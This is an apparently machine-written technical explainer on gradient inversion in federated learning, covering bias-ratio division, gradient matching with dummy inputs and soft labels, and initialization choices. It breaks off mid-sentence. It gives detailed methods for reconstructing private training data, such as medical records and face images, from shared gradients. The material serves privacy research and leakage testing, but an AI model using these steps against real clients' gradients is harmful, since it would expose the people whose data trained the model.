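# Recovering a fully connected layer's inputs by matching its gradients with dummy inputs and soft labels

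## Shared gradients, fully connected layers and soft labels

Gradient inversion reconstructs private training data from the gradients that machines exchange while training a model together. In one family of methods, an observer who knows the model starts with a dummy input and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts both until this gradient equals the one a participant shared. If only one input fits that gradient, the dummy input is then the same as the private one.

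Regulators already act on this possibility. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, which gradient inversion could expose, and the project went no further. Misjudging this risk could mean abandoning a useful project unnecessarily or exposing patients' records.

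### Training, and what the machines share

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. During training the network makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the correct label into a single number. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

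w ← w − η g

Here g is the gradient, usually averaged over a batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

For a given architecture and loss, the gradient depends almost entirely on the weights, inputs and labels. Ordinary training computes the gradient from all three, while gradient inversion uses the weights and the gradient to estimate the inputs and labels.

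This matters when the gradient leaves the machine that computed it, as it does in federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for training one model on many devices, called clients, under the direction of a central server. The server sends out the current weights. Each selected client computes an update on its own data and sends back only the update. The server combines the updates and starts another round.

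The arrangement comes in two standard forms. In FedSGD, client k computes the average gradient g_k over its local data (or over one batch of it) at the current weights and returns that. The server weights each gradient by the client's share of the examples, n_k/n, and takes one step:

w ← w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k

In FedAvg, each client takes several gradient steps locally before sending its weights to the server, which averages the clients' weights. A client with 600 examples and a batch size of 50 takes 12 steps in one pass over its data, but the server has only the weights from before the first step and after the last.

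After a single step, the change in the weights is −η g, so an observer who knows the learning rate η can divide the change by −η to recover the gradient g exactly. After 12 steps, the change combines 12 gradients, each taken at different weights, and the observer never sees the 11 sets of weights in between. The method is therefore easiest to understand for FedSGD, where each update is a single step.

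McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to save communication rather than to hide data, but they also claimed that federated learning in general benefits privacy. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. They qualified this in a footnote, noting that if the model's inputs record only which words a text contains, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected attacks on dense models to be harder, though still possible.

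### From a layer to a loss

A fully connected layer takes an input vector x and computes

z = Wx + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a vector of constants. Every entry of z depends on every entry of x. An "unbiased" layer is one without b. For an image, x is the list of all its pixel values.

If this layer is the last in a classifier, z holds one score per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

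p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_i)

If the classes cat, dog and horse have scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, the exponentials of those scores are close to 5, 3 and 2, so p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −Σ y_k log p_k, where y is the label written as one number per class. It is small when the model puts high probability on the classes that y favours. Its derivative with respect to the scores has a very simple form, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) sets out:

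δ = p − y

This vector δ, the error signal, gives the amount by which the model's probability for each class is above or below the label. The gradient for every weight in the layer is computed from δ. Since p and y each sum to 1, the entries of δ sum to 0.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard (or one-hot) label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, such as (1, 0, 0) for a cat. A soft label spreads the probability across classes. Two common training methods produce soft labels, and an observer may encounter either method.

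The first is label smoothing, which is used to make models less overconfident. It mixes the hard label y with a uniform distribution over the K classes, so with a smoothing factor ε the label becomes (1 − ε)y + ε/K. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) gives a three-class example in which a factor of 0.3 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The Inception experiments used a factor of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, which leaves 0.9001 on the correct class and 0.0001 on each of the others. Smoothing cut their error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

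(Struppek and colleagues also found that smoothing makes a trained model leak more. Their subject was model inversion, which draws typical features of a class out of a finished model. That result says nothing direct about gradients.)

Mixup blends the inputs as well as the labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples and a number λ between 0 and 1, and train on

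x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j,  ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

With λ = 0.7, a cat picture and a horse picture blend into an image that is 70% cat and 30% horse in every pixel, with the label (0.7, 0, 0.3). For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Zhang and colleagues got their best results when most draws of λ fell near 0 or 1, so most blends were almost entirely one image. On the smaller CIFAR image sets, they drew λ evenly between 0 and 1. This matters when testing for leaks because the client computed its gradient on the blend, so a flawless inversion returns the blend rather than either photograph.

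For the prediction p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three labels give different losses and different error signals. (In practice mixup would change the input and so the prediction too; the table holds p fixed to isolate the effect of the label.)

| Label | y | Cross-entropy loss | Error signal p − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | (1, 0, 0) | 0.693 | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Smoothed, factor 0.3 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.836 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
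| Mixup, λ = 0.7 | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.968 | (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1) |

Soft labels are also useful to an observer searching for an unknown label, however the client trains. An observer who searches by small adjustments cannot use hard labels, because no small step leads from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), but a soft label can change gradually from one to the other. The observer's guess is therefore a soft label even when the true label is hard. A common way to keep the guess a valid set of probabilities is to adjust three unrestricted numbers and pass them through softmax. Softmax never outputs an exact 0 or 1, so the guess can get arbitrarily close to a hard label but never equal it. Struppek and colleagues also trained with negative smoothing, which at a factor of −0.3 gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). This is not a probability distribution, so a softmax guess cannot get close to it.

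### What the observer knows

The observer knows the model's architecture, the loss function, the current weights and the true gradient, which one client computed at those weights on its private data. The observer doesn't have the input or the label.

An attacker who takes part in training needs effort only to obtain the gradient, because participants must share the model's structure and weights to train a common model. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) accordingly treats the model as a white box, and names the central server as a possible observer of the gradients or, where participants exchange gradients directly, a neighbour. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, likewise state that outsiders generally cannot access the local data or labels but may see the uploaded gradients.

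Some published tests do not keep to this boundary. Valadi and colleagues give the observer the true label and search only for the input. This is a sensible choice for a study of whether attacks fail, because knowing the label makes the attack easier, so a failure is stronger evidence. For the same reason, a success would be weaker evidence that an attack works without the label.

The observer may also get only one gradient from a client. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, distinguish federations of organisations, which stay available throughout training, from federations of phones and similar devices, which may each take part in only one round. An attack that needs several gradients from the same client is of little use against these devices.

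Attacks also rest on an assumption about the server's conduct. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives. Valadi and colleagues define it as a server that does not modify the model, the loss or the training procedure, or interfere with what runs on the client. A malicious or "active" server changes the weights, or even the architecture, before sending the model out, so that the returned gradients reveal more. *TIGER* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, notes that clients who can audit the model may notice such changes. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a detector that runs statistical checks on the received parameters before local training begins.

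The method assumes an honest-but-curious server, which sends the client the genuine model and analyzes the returned gradients afterwards on its own machine. The client therefore has no sign of the attack, and checking the received model offers no protection. However, some authors call any attacking server "malicious", including one that only analyzes the gradients it receives.

### How gradient matching developed

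*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) presented its attack as overturning a long-standing belief that gradients are safe to share. That seems a fair description of practice, since hospitals were training models jointly on the understanding that patient data never left the building. But doubts had already appeared in print, as the footnote by McMahan and colleagues shows.

The cryptographers Phong, Aono and colleagues published the first exact result in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017). They showed that anyone who has the gradient of a linear layer with a bias can recover the layer's input by dividing one part of the gradient by another. They used this result to argue for encrypting gradients, with an overhead they judged tolerable. The attack required a fully connected layer and a batch of one.

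Those limits prompted Wang, Song and colleagues' *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018, published at a 2019 conference), which aimed to let a server reconstruct the data of one chosen client. Their main tool was a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator also had to recognise which client's data it was given, but the server had no client data to train it on, so they made substitutes. Starting from random noise, they adjusted a set of images until the shared model produced nearly the same update from them as the client had sent, with an added penalty to keep the images smooth. This is gradient matching, though they didn't call it that. They used the resulting images to train the discriminator and took their final reconstructions from the generator.

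Zhu, Liu and Han used gradient matching alone. Their method, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), adjusts a dummy input and a dummy label together until their gradient matches the true one, and it needs neither a generator nor any knowledge of the class. They reported near-identical copies of the private images, for images of up to 64 × 64 pixels and batches of up to eight, and believed DLG was the first algorithm to recover private training data from shared gradients. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, give a more convincing account of who contributed what. They credit Phong and colleagues with the division trick, Wang and colleagues with the first use of gradient matching, and DLG with the stand-alone attack. They add that Wang and colleagues did not realise gradient matching would work better by itself.

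Valadi and colleagues observe that later attacks in this family still use the same matching objective and differ mainly in what they assume about the observer and what extra knowledge they add. Ren and Zhang's paper of November 2026 still uses the squared distance between two gradients.

### The procedure in outline

1. The observer records the true gradient, together with the weights at which the client computed it.
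2. The observer makes up a dummy input and a dummy soft label, often from random numbers.
3. The observer runs both through the same model and loss, and so obtains the dummy gradient.
4. The observer measures the distance between the dummy gradient and the true gradient, the matching loss, and changes the dummy input and dummy soft label step by step to shrink it.
5. When the matching loss stops falling, the observer asks whether the dummy input really is the private input, because a wrong input can sometimes match perfectly too.

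## Why a linear layer's gradient contains its input

An observer can often recover a layer's input without a search. The division trick of Phong and colleagues follows from the chain rule in a few lines and needs a layer with a bias and a gradient from a single example.

### The chain rule for one example

Take a layer z = Wx + b anywhere in a network. Its output number r is

z_r = W_r1 x_1 + W_r2 x_2 + … + b_r

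The weight W_rc multiplies the input x_c and affects no output except z_r. If W_rc grows by a small amount, z_r grows by x_c times as much. The loss L then changes by δ_r times the change in z_r, because δ_r (entry r of the error signal) is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_r. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

∂L/∂W_rc = δ_r x_c

Nothing multiplies the bias b_r, so its own rate is 1:

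∂L/∂b_r = δ_r

For the whole layer, then,

weight gradient = δxᵀ,  bias gradient = δ

The expression δxᵀ is an outer product, a grid in which the cell at row r and column c holds δ_r times x_c. Each row of the grid is therefore a copy of the input multiplied by one number, and the bias gradient lists those numbers. Dividing a row by its own number leaves the input:

(row r of the weight gradient) / (entry r of the bias gradient) = δ_r xᵀ / δ_r = xᵀ

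This quotient is the bias ratio. It exists whenever δ_r is not zero, and one row that meets this condition is enough to recover the input. Accordingly, *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input* (2021) reports that a fully connected network with a single hidden node can reveal a single input, whatever the network's depth.

The error signal δ_r depends on the label, the loss function and every later layer, but it cancels in the division. The division also doesn't use the weights, so someone who intercepted a gradient could carry it out without seeing the model, provided they knew which numbers belonged to which layer.

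The value of the bias does not matter, because the ratio uses only gradients, and a bias that equals 0 still has a gradient. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) states the result for a non-zero bias entry, which is stricter than necessary. However, Zhu and Blaschko point out that the ratio cannot be used if the bias is removed from the layer.

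For the output layer of a classifier with softmax and cross-entropy, the observer gets the label too. There δ = p − y, and the observer already has δ from the bias gradient. Running the recovered x through the layer gives the prediction p(x), so

y = p(x) − δ

This makes no assumption about the client's label type, so it recovers a hard label, a smoothed label or a mixup blend equally well.

### A layer with three classes

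As an example, suppose an output layer has two inputs and three classes. Its weight matrix W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its bias is b = (0, 0, 0). The private input is x = (1, 2), and the private label is y = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a smoothed label for the first class.

The client computes the scores z = (1, 2, 0). Softmax turns them into the probabilities p ≈ (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), with the second class most likely. The error signal is δ = p − y ≈ (−0.555, 0.565, −0.010). The client then shares the middle two columns of this table.

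| Row | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Bias ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5553, −1.1105) | −0.5553 | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (0.5652, 1.1305) | 0.5652 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (−0.0100, −0.0199) | −0.0100 | (1, 2) |

All three rows give x = (1, 2). The observer puts this through the layer, gets the same p as the client did, and subtracts the bias gradient:

y ≈ (0.2447, 0.6652, 0.0900) − (−0.5553, 0.5652, −0.0100) = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)

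If the ratios differ between rows by more than rounding can explain, the gradient did not come from one unaltered example.

The example also shows why a well-known shortcut fails with soft labels. With a hard label, p − y is negative only for the true class, since every other class has a label of 0 and a positive probability. Zhao and colleagues used this in 2020 to read the label from the signs in the last layer's gradient. Here the first and third entries of δ are both negative, so the signs alone don't identify the class, let alone the label's probabilities. Wang, Liang and He (2024) point out in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* that the true class's entry of p − y can also be positive when its label is below 1. The formula y = p(x) − δ avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on signs.

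### Which row to divide by

All three rows give the same inputs when the gradients are exact, but the third is a poor choice in practice because its bias gradient is so close to zero. Dividing the rounded figures in the table gives 1.9998 for the second input from row 1, 2.0002 from row 2, and 1.99 from row 3. The bias gradient is the divisor, and it is about 56 times smaller in row 3 than in row 1, so a rounding error of the same size changes the result about 56 times as much.

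Noise makes this much worse. If the bias gradient in row r is off by an amount e, the observer recovers x multiplied by δ_r/(δ_r + e). With e = 0.005 in every row, row 1 gives (1.01, 2.02) and row 2 gives (0.99, 1.98), both close to the true input. Row 3 gives (2.01, 4.01), about double the true input. With e = 0.01, the third bias entry changes sign and becomes almost zero, so the recovered input is roughly (−326, −652).

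(Ordinary computer arithmetic is not much of a threat here. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits rather than a fixed number of decimals, so a small δ_r survives with about the same relative precision as a large one. The danger comes from errors of a fixed size, such as coarse rounding before transmission or deliberately added noise.)

Zhu and Blaschko suggest that an observer with several imperfect copies of the input average them. In the example with e = 0.005, a plain average gives (1.34, 2.67), because the bad row counts as much as the good ones. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use a better rule: they discard rows whose bias gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size and weight the others by the square of the bias gradient. They designed this for batches, but it also works for one example, where the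 weighted average is the least-squares fit of a single input to all the rows. In the example it gives (1.00, 2.00). The result is this accurate partly because the errors in the first two rows happen to cancel, but the third row also has almost no influence now.

If every entry of δ is zero, no row is usable. At a softmax output, this happens when the prediction equals the label. With a hard label, that is impossible in exact arithmetic because softmax cannot output exactly 1, though a very confident model's output can round to 1. With a soft label, it can happen at ordinary scores. If the private input in the example had been (ln 8, 0), or about (2.08, 0), the prediction would have been exactly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the whole gradient would have been zero, so the input could not have been recovered from it.

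Rows of a middle layer's weight gradient can also be zero because of ReLU, which many networks apply after each layer. ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If z_r is negative, small changes in it don't affect the loss, so δ_r = 0 and the whole row r of the weight gradient is zero. *No More Guessing* (2026) therefore states that exact recovery from a neuron requires the neuron to be active and its bias gradient to be non-zero.

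Training makes gradients smaller, but that alone offers little protection. If every entry of δ shrinks a thousandfold, every row of the weight gradient does too, and the ratios between them stay the same. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) observed in *Inverting Gradients* that gradients were much smaller in trained networks than in untrained ones, but rarely exactly zero.

### Working back through several layers

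Geiping and colleagues extended the result from one layer to a stack. Their Proposition 3.1 states that a network's gradients uniquely determine its input if two conditions hold. First, the network has a fully connected layer with a bias, and every layer before it is also fully connected, with or without a bias. Second, for each of these layers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry. The layers after the biased one can be of any kind.

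The proof is also a recipe:

1. At the layer with a bias, read δ from the bias gradient and recover the layer's input x with the bias ratio.
2. Compute Wᵀδ, the derivative of the loss with respect to x. The observer has both factors.
3. This x is the output of the layer before. Pass the derivative back through that layer's activation function to get the earlier layer's own error signal. For ReLU, keep the entries where x is positive and set the others to 0.
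4. Divide a row of the earlier layer's weight gradient by a non-zero entry of that error signal. The result is the earlier layer's input. Repeat from step 2 until the first layer.

The earlier layers need no bias because step 3 supplies the missing denominators. If the first layer has a bias, the observer can divide there directly and skip the recursion.

Suppose the layer in the worked example follows another fully connected layer, which has no bias, weight rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and a ReLU. The private input is now u = (3, 1). The first layer maps it to (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the rest of the calculation is the same as before. The observer recovers x = (1, 2) by division and computes Wᵀδ ≈ (−0.555, 0.565). Both entries of x are positive, so ReLU passes this gradient back unchanged, and it is also the first layer's error signal. The first row of that layer's weight gradient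 is about (−1.666, −0.555), and dividing it by −0.555 gives (3, 1).

The proof in the appendix to *Inverting Gradients* needs one correction. It picks an entry where the derivative after the ReLU is non-zero and treats the derivative before the ReLU as equal to it, but the two are equal only where the unit is active. For an inactive unit, the row of the weight gradient is all zeros, so dividing it by that non-zero derivative gives an "input" of zeros. Chen and Campbell's lemma correctly requires both the derivative with respect to the output and the slope of the activation function to be non-zero. An observer can easily apply this condition, because the x recovered in step 1 shows which units were active.

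The observer doesn't need to invert other common activation functions, because it already has their outputs and can compute their slopes from them. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) lists these slopes. For an output x, the slope is x(1 − x) for a sigmoid and 1 − x² for tanh.

Wang, Liang and He worked with a four-layer network that had no biases. They used assumptions about the label to find the last layer's input, then applied the same backward steps. Their method produced better images than DLG and took less time.

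### Why convolutions are different

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one. Division at the last layer gives the label and the features that enter that layer, which are often revealing, but not the original image.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, illustrate the effect with a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter. Number the pixels x_1 to x_9, row by row. The filter fits in four positions and so produces four outputs, with error signals δ_1 to δ_4. Its top-left weight, w_1, meets a different pixel each time, and its gradient adds up all four meetings:

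∂L/∂w_1 = δ_1 x_1 + δ_2 x_2 + δ_3 x_4 + δ_4 x_5

The filter has a single bias, used at all four positions, so the bias gradient is δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + δ_4. Dividing a filter weight's gradient by the bias gradient gives an average of four pixels weighted by their error signals, or a plain average if the error signals are equal. In a fully connected layer, each weight multiplies one input once. Chen and Campbell give this as the reason that the closed form exists for fully connected layers and generally fails for convolutional ones.

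The sums still contain information about the image, since each weight in the filter gives one equation. This filter gives four equations for nine unknown pixels, and three filters give twelve. An observer who knew every δ could solve for the image if nine of the equations were independent. However, the bias gradient gives only the sum of the δ's for each filter.

In the 2025 paper by Eltaras and colleagues, the observer gets the individual values from the fully connected layer. The observer first uses the bias ratio at the first fully connected layer, then computes Wᵀδ and passes it back through the activation function, as in the recursion above. This gives the error signal at every position of the last convolutional layer. Given that signal, the layer's weight gradients are linear equations in its input. Solving them gives the output of the previous layer, and the observer repeats the process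 towards the image.

The number of filters sets the limit. Each filter has separate weights for each input channel (such as red, green and blue), so the observer can solve one channel at a time, and needs at least as many filters as

(width × height of the input) / (number of weights in the filter per channel)

A layer with 5 × 5 filters needs 41 of them for a 32 × 32 image, which is plausible, but a layer with 3 × 3 filters needs an implausible 5,576 for a 224 × 224 image. For large early layers, Eltaras and colleagues therefore use a second set of equations, called parameter constraints. If the observer can undo the activation function and recover the layer's output z, then z and the known weights also constrain the input. ReLU makes this less effective, because an output of 0 could have come from any negative number.

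Zhu and Blaschko introduced both sets of equations and concluded that convolutional networks provide relatively few useful gradient equations. Eltaras and colleagues disagree about the deeper layers, where the images are smaller and there are more filters, so the weights outnumber the outputs. Their counting argument is convincing. On the example images in their paper, their method took about 6 seconds on average, with a mean squared error near 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 61 seconds and 0.09 for DLG. On another set of images, it took 2.5 seconds, compared with 232 for Zhu and Blaschko's method. However, the networks were small, and a few images chosen for display are weak evidence of how often the method would fail.

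Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, also share weights by applying the same linear layer to every token (a word or piece of a word). The layer's weight gradient is therefore a sum over tokens, which *SOMP* (2026) describes as a matrix product, with one outer product for each token. This makes the gradient from a single sentence more like that of a batch than that of one example.

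### When division is enough

With one example, an unaltered gradient and a usable bias gradient in the first layer, the observer doesn't need to search for the input. Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient recovers it exactly in a fraction of a second. If gradient matching fails in a leakage test with this set-up, the failure shows only that the search got stuck. A success is not much of an achievement either, because division would have recovered the same input.

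Gradient matching becomes worthwhile in four situations:

- **The bias is missing.** Each row still gives the direction of x but not its length, and more than one length can fit the gradient exactly. If a later fully connected layer has a bias, the recursion may remove the problem.
- **The client averaged several examples.** The bias ratio is then a mixture of their inputs, with weights that sum to 1, as Bouros and Liavas show.
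- **Something altered the gradient.** The client may have added noise, rounded the numbers or dropped some of them. Several local training steps before sharing have a similar effect.
- **Other kinds of layer come first.** Division gives the features that reach the fully connected layer, and the observer still has to find an image that produces them. Chen and Campbell combine the two approaches here: they solve each convolutional layer's equations as far as possible, then use gradient matching to choose among the inputs that remain.

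## Choosing the starting dummy input and soft label

When division is not enough to recover the input, the observer has to search for it, starting from a guess at both the input and the label. Gradient matching adjusts that guess step by step to reduce the difference between its gradients and the observed ones, so the starting guess can determine where the search ends.

The starting dummy input can determine which input the search recovers, even in a tiny layer with one input x, two classes with weights 1 and 0, and no bias. In this example, the observer already knows that the label is (1, 0). The first entry of the gradient is −x/(1 + eˣ), and the second is the same number with the opposite sign. A private input of 0.5 makes the first entry −0.189, but so does an input of about 2.51, so the matching loss is zero at both. A search with small steps ends at 0.5 if it starts below about 1.28,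 and at 2.51 if it starts above.

### Starting values for the input

Zhu and colleagues drew each entry of DLG's dummy input from Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* describes Gaussian noise as the most common choice, and also lists attacks that start from uniform noise or a constant value.

If pixels run from 0 to 1, about 66% of the values in standard Gaussian noise fall outside the valid range. For a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, the expected initial squared error is 1.25 with Gaussian noise, 0.083 with uniform noise between 0 and 1, and zero with a constant mid-grey start. But many training programs rescale pixels to a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, which makes Gaussian noise about the right size. The starting dummy input should suit the values that enter the layer, which may differ from those in the image file.

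Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested how much the starting image matters. They attacked 100 images from each dataset with 10 random seeds and stopped each search after 300 steps. Their "patterned" start fills a small patch with random noise and repeats it across the image. They also tried solid colours and, as an ideal case, a real image from the same class as the private one. The table gives the average number of steps in successful runs, then the success rate. LFW is a set of face photographs.

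| Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91 steps, 87.1% | 125 steps, 100% | 71 steps, 86% |
| Patterned, 2 × 2 | 28 steps, 97.3% | 62 steps, 98.1% | 25 steps, 100% |
| Dark | 34 steps, 99% | 58 steps, 100% | 34 steps, 100% |
| Light | 52 steps, 100% | 65 steps, 100% | 51 steps, 100% |
| Green | 78 steps, 96% | 61 steps, 88% | 28 steps, 100% |
| Same-class image | 23 steps, 100% | 35 steps, 100% | 13 steps, 100% |

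The alternatives that Wei and colleagues tested were always faster than random noise, but green had a lower success rate than noise on CIFAR-100. Their conclusion that the alternatives always beat noise therefore holds only for speed. Many of the searches that failed with noise only needed more steps. On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 100 steps to 300 increased the success rate with noise from 35.6% to 75.4%.

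That 75.4% is hard to reconcile with the 87.1% in the table, which has the same 300-step limit. It is also the same figure the paper reports for DLG, which adjusts both the label and the input, whereas the paper's own attack fixes the label first. Some of the apparent benefit of the patterned start may therefore come from fixing the label.

They also offered a theoretical reason to start close to the answer. After T steps, they argued, the remaining loss is at most

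2L‖x₀ − x*‖² / T

where x₀ is the start, x* is the best input, and L limits how quickly the slope can change. Halving the initial distance would cut the bound to a quarter. But the bound assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and the one-input layer above already breaks this assumption. Its matching loss is zero at 0.5 and at 2.51 but positive in between, which is impossible for a convex function. The survey repeats the bound as a guarantee of convergence, but for this problem it is only a reason to expect that closer starts tend to help.

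Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, but Wei and colleagues also attacked two networks with a single fully connected hidden layer, trained on tables of personal or medical attributes. On census records, their attack and DLG both recovered at least 99% of the records. On breast cancer records, their attack recovered all of them and DLG only 35%. The two attacks again differ in both the starting input and the treatment of the label, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. If the first layer had a bias, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradients would have recovered the records without any search.

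Later results suggest that the choice matters less for some attacks. *GI-SMN* (2024) compared standard Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of ImageNet photographs, and its PSNR (a score for closeness to the original image, in decibels; higher is better) varied by no more than 5%. In *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023), Wei, Liu and colleagues kept the patterned start as their default. On CIFAR-10, their patterned attack succeeded 97.3% of the time and took 28 steps on average, while the attack from *Inverting Gradients* succeeded 98.5% of the time and took 2,135.

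Some attacks start from a better guess than noise. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) uses a generative model to produce the starting image and then refines it by gradient matching. This combination gave the best results in almost all of the paper's comparisons. However, Bouros and Liavas point out that an attacker may have no data similar enough to the client's to train a suitable generator.

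Bouros and Liavas start from standard Gaussian noise when they search directly for an image. After each step, they set pixels below 0 to 0 and pixels above 1 to 1. Doing this to the starting noise would turn half the pixels black and about 16% white. When they search for the features inside a network, they start from uniform noise between 0 and 1, because features that have passed through ReLU are never negative.

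### Restarts

A restart repeats the whole search from a new random guess. If each start succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n starts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each start succeeds with probability q = 0.871, at least one of two starts would succeed 98.3% of the time. With q = 0.05, even 16 starts would produce a success only 56% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that starts are independent, whereas some images are difficult from any start.

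*Inverting Gradients* allowed 16 restarts for the older combination of squared distance and the L-BFGS optimiser, because bad starts often made it fail. This combination averaged 46.25 dB on a small untrained network, but only 6.90 dB on a trained ResNet, a deeper convolutional network. More restarts help little if the loss or the optimiser causes the failure.

The attacker also has to choose among the results of different starts without seeing the private input. Bouros and Liavas ran two starts of 25,000 steps each and kept the candidate with the lowest objective from either run. Valadi and colleagues ran 30 starts per model in their ImageNet test, but chose which result to show partly by its similarity to the true image, which an attacker can't do. Choosing this way is reasonable in a study that mostly reports failures, but it would exaggerate a success.

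Another option is to combine the runs. Yin (2021) observed in *See Through Gradients* that different random seeds are likely to lead to different minima. In convolutional networks, the resulting images often show the same content in slightly different positions. Yin aligned and averaged the images, then penalised each run for deviating from the average.

A tester who holds the private data can also check whether a better start would have helped. Valadi and colleagues mixed the true image with varying amounts of noise and started the attack from each mixture. For two models, Swin-T and SwinV2-T adapted to small images, the attack produced accurate reconstructions even from pure noise. For three others, the reconstructions got steadily worse as the start got noisier, which suggests that much of their detail came from the start rather than the gradient. These reconstructions were still better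 than their noisy starts, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to an added smoothness penalty, which removes noise from any image.

### A label that derivatives can adjust

Derivatives can't adjust a hard label, which has no small steps between classes. DLG therefore keeps a free vector v, with one number per class, and uses softmax(v) as the dummy soft label. The observer can then adjust v with the same derivatives that adjust the input. If v = (t, 0, 0), the label moves towards the hard label (1, 0, 0) as t grows:

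| t | Probability of class 1 | Gap to 1 | Change in probability per unit of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.99991 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |

The gap shrinks but never reaches zero. Each further tenfold reduction requires t to increase by about 2.3, and progress slows because the slope shrinks along with the gap. This rarely matters for identifying the class, since the observer can take the largest entry.

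A small softmax slope matters more at the start. If the observer begins with v = (10, 0, 0) and the true class is the second one, the slope is about 2,400 times smaller than at v = (0, 0, 0), so the label hardly changes. DLG draws v from a standard normal distribution, which usually avoids such extreme labels.

### A start that never moves

In a softmax layer without a bias term, a gradient-based search can't move if the dummy input and the label logits all start at zero, because the gradients of the matching loss with respect to both are zero there. For an image, this start is a black picture with equal probability for every class.

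With a zero input, the layer's scores are all zero, so its prediction gives every class the same probability. The dummy soft label does too, so the dummy error signal δ′ = p(x′) − y′ is zero. Let G be the true gradient and D = ‖δ′x′ᵀ − G‖² the squared matching loss. For any small changes in the input and label,

d(δ′x′ᵀ) = (dδ′)x′ᵀ + δ′(dx′)ᵀ = 0, because x′ = 0 and δ′ = 0

dD = 2⟨δ′x′ᵀ − G, d(δ′x′ᵀ)⟩ = 0

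The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Every derivative is zero, so an optimiser that follows derivatives doesn't move. In the earlier three-class example, with the bias removed, the matching loss would stay at 3.14. Changing the input and the label together can lower the loss, so the point isn't a minimum. A bias also prevents the problem, since its gradient contains δ′ without multiplying it by the input.

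A small offset from zero is enough to start the search, but its sign matters. In the same example, the private input is (1, 2) and the label mostly favours class 1. If the dummy input starts at (0.1, 0.1), the first step raises the dummy label for class 1, but if it starts at (−0.1, −0.1), the first step lowers class 1 and raises class 2. This is a good reason to start in the valid range when the true inputs are never negative.

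A zero input does work if the dummy label differs from the prediction. The derivative with respect to the input is then

∂D/∂x′ = −2(δ · δ′)x

so the first step lies exactly along the line of the private input. If the observer guesses a hard label for class c, the step goes towards the private input when δ_c is negative, and directly away from it when δ_c is positive. In the example, guessing class 1 moves the dummy input towards (1, 2), while guessing class 2 moves it towards (−1, −2). A wrong label can therefore mislead the search from the first step.

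### Reading the label before the search

The observer can avoid this risk by finding the label first and then adjusting only the input. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) did this for hard labels with the sign rule, which picks the only class with a negative entry in the error signal.

An unbiased layer has no bias gradient from which to read these signs directly. But row r of its weight gradient is δ_r xᵀ, so multiplying rows i and j entry by entry and adding the results gives

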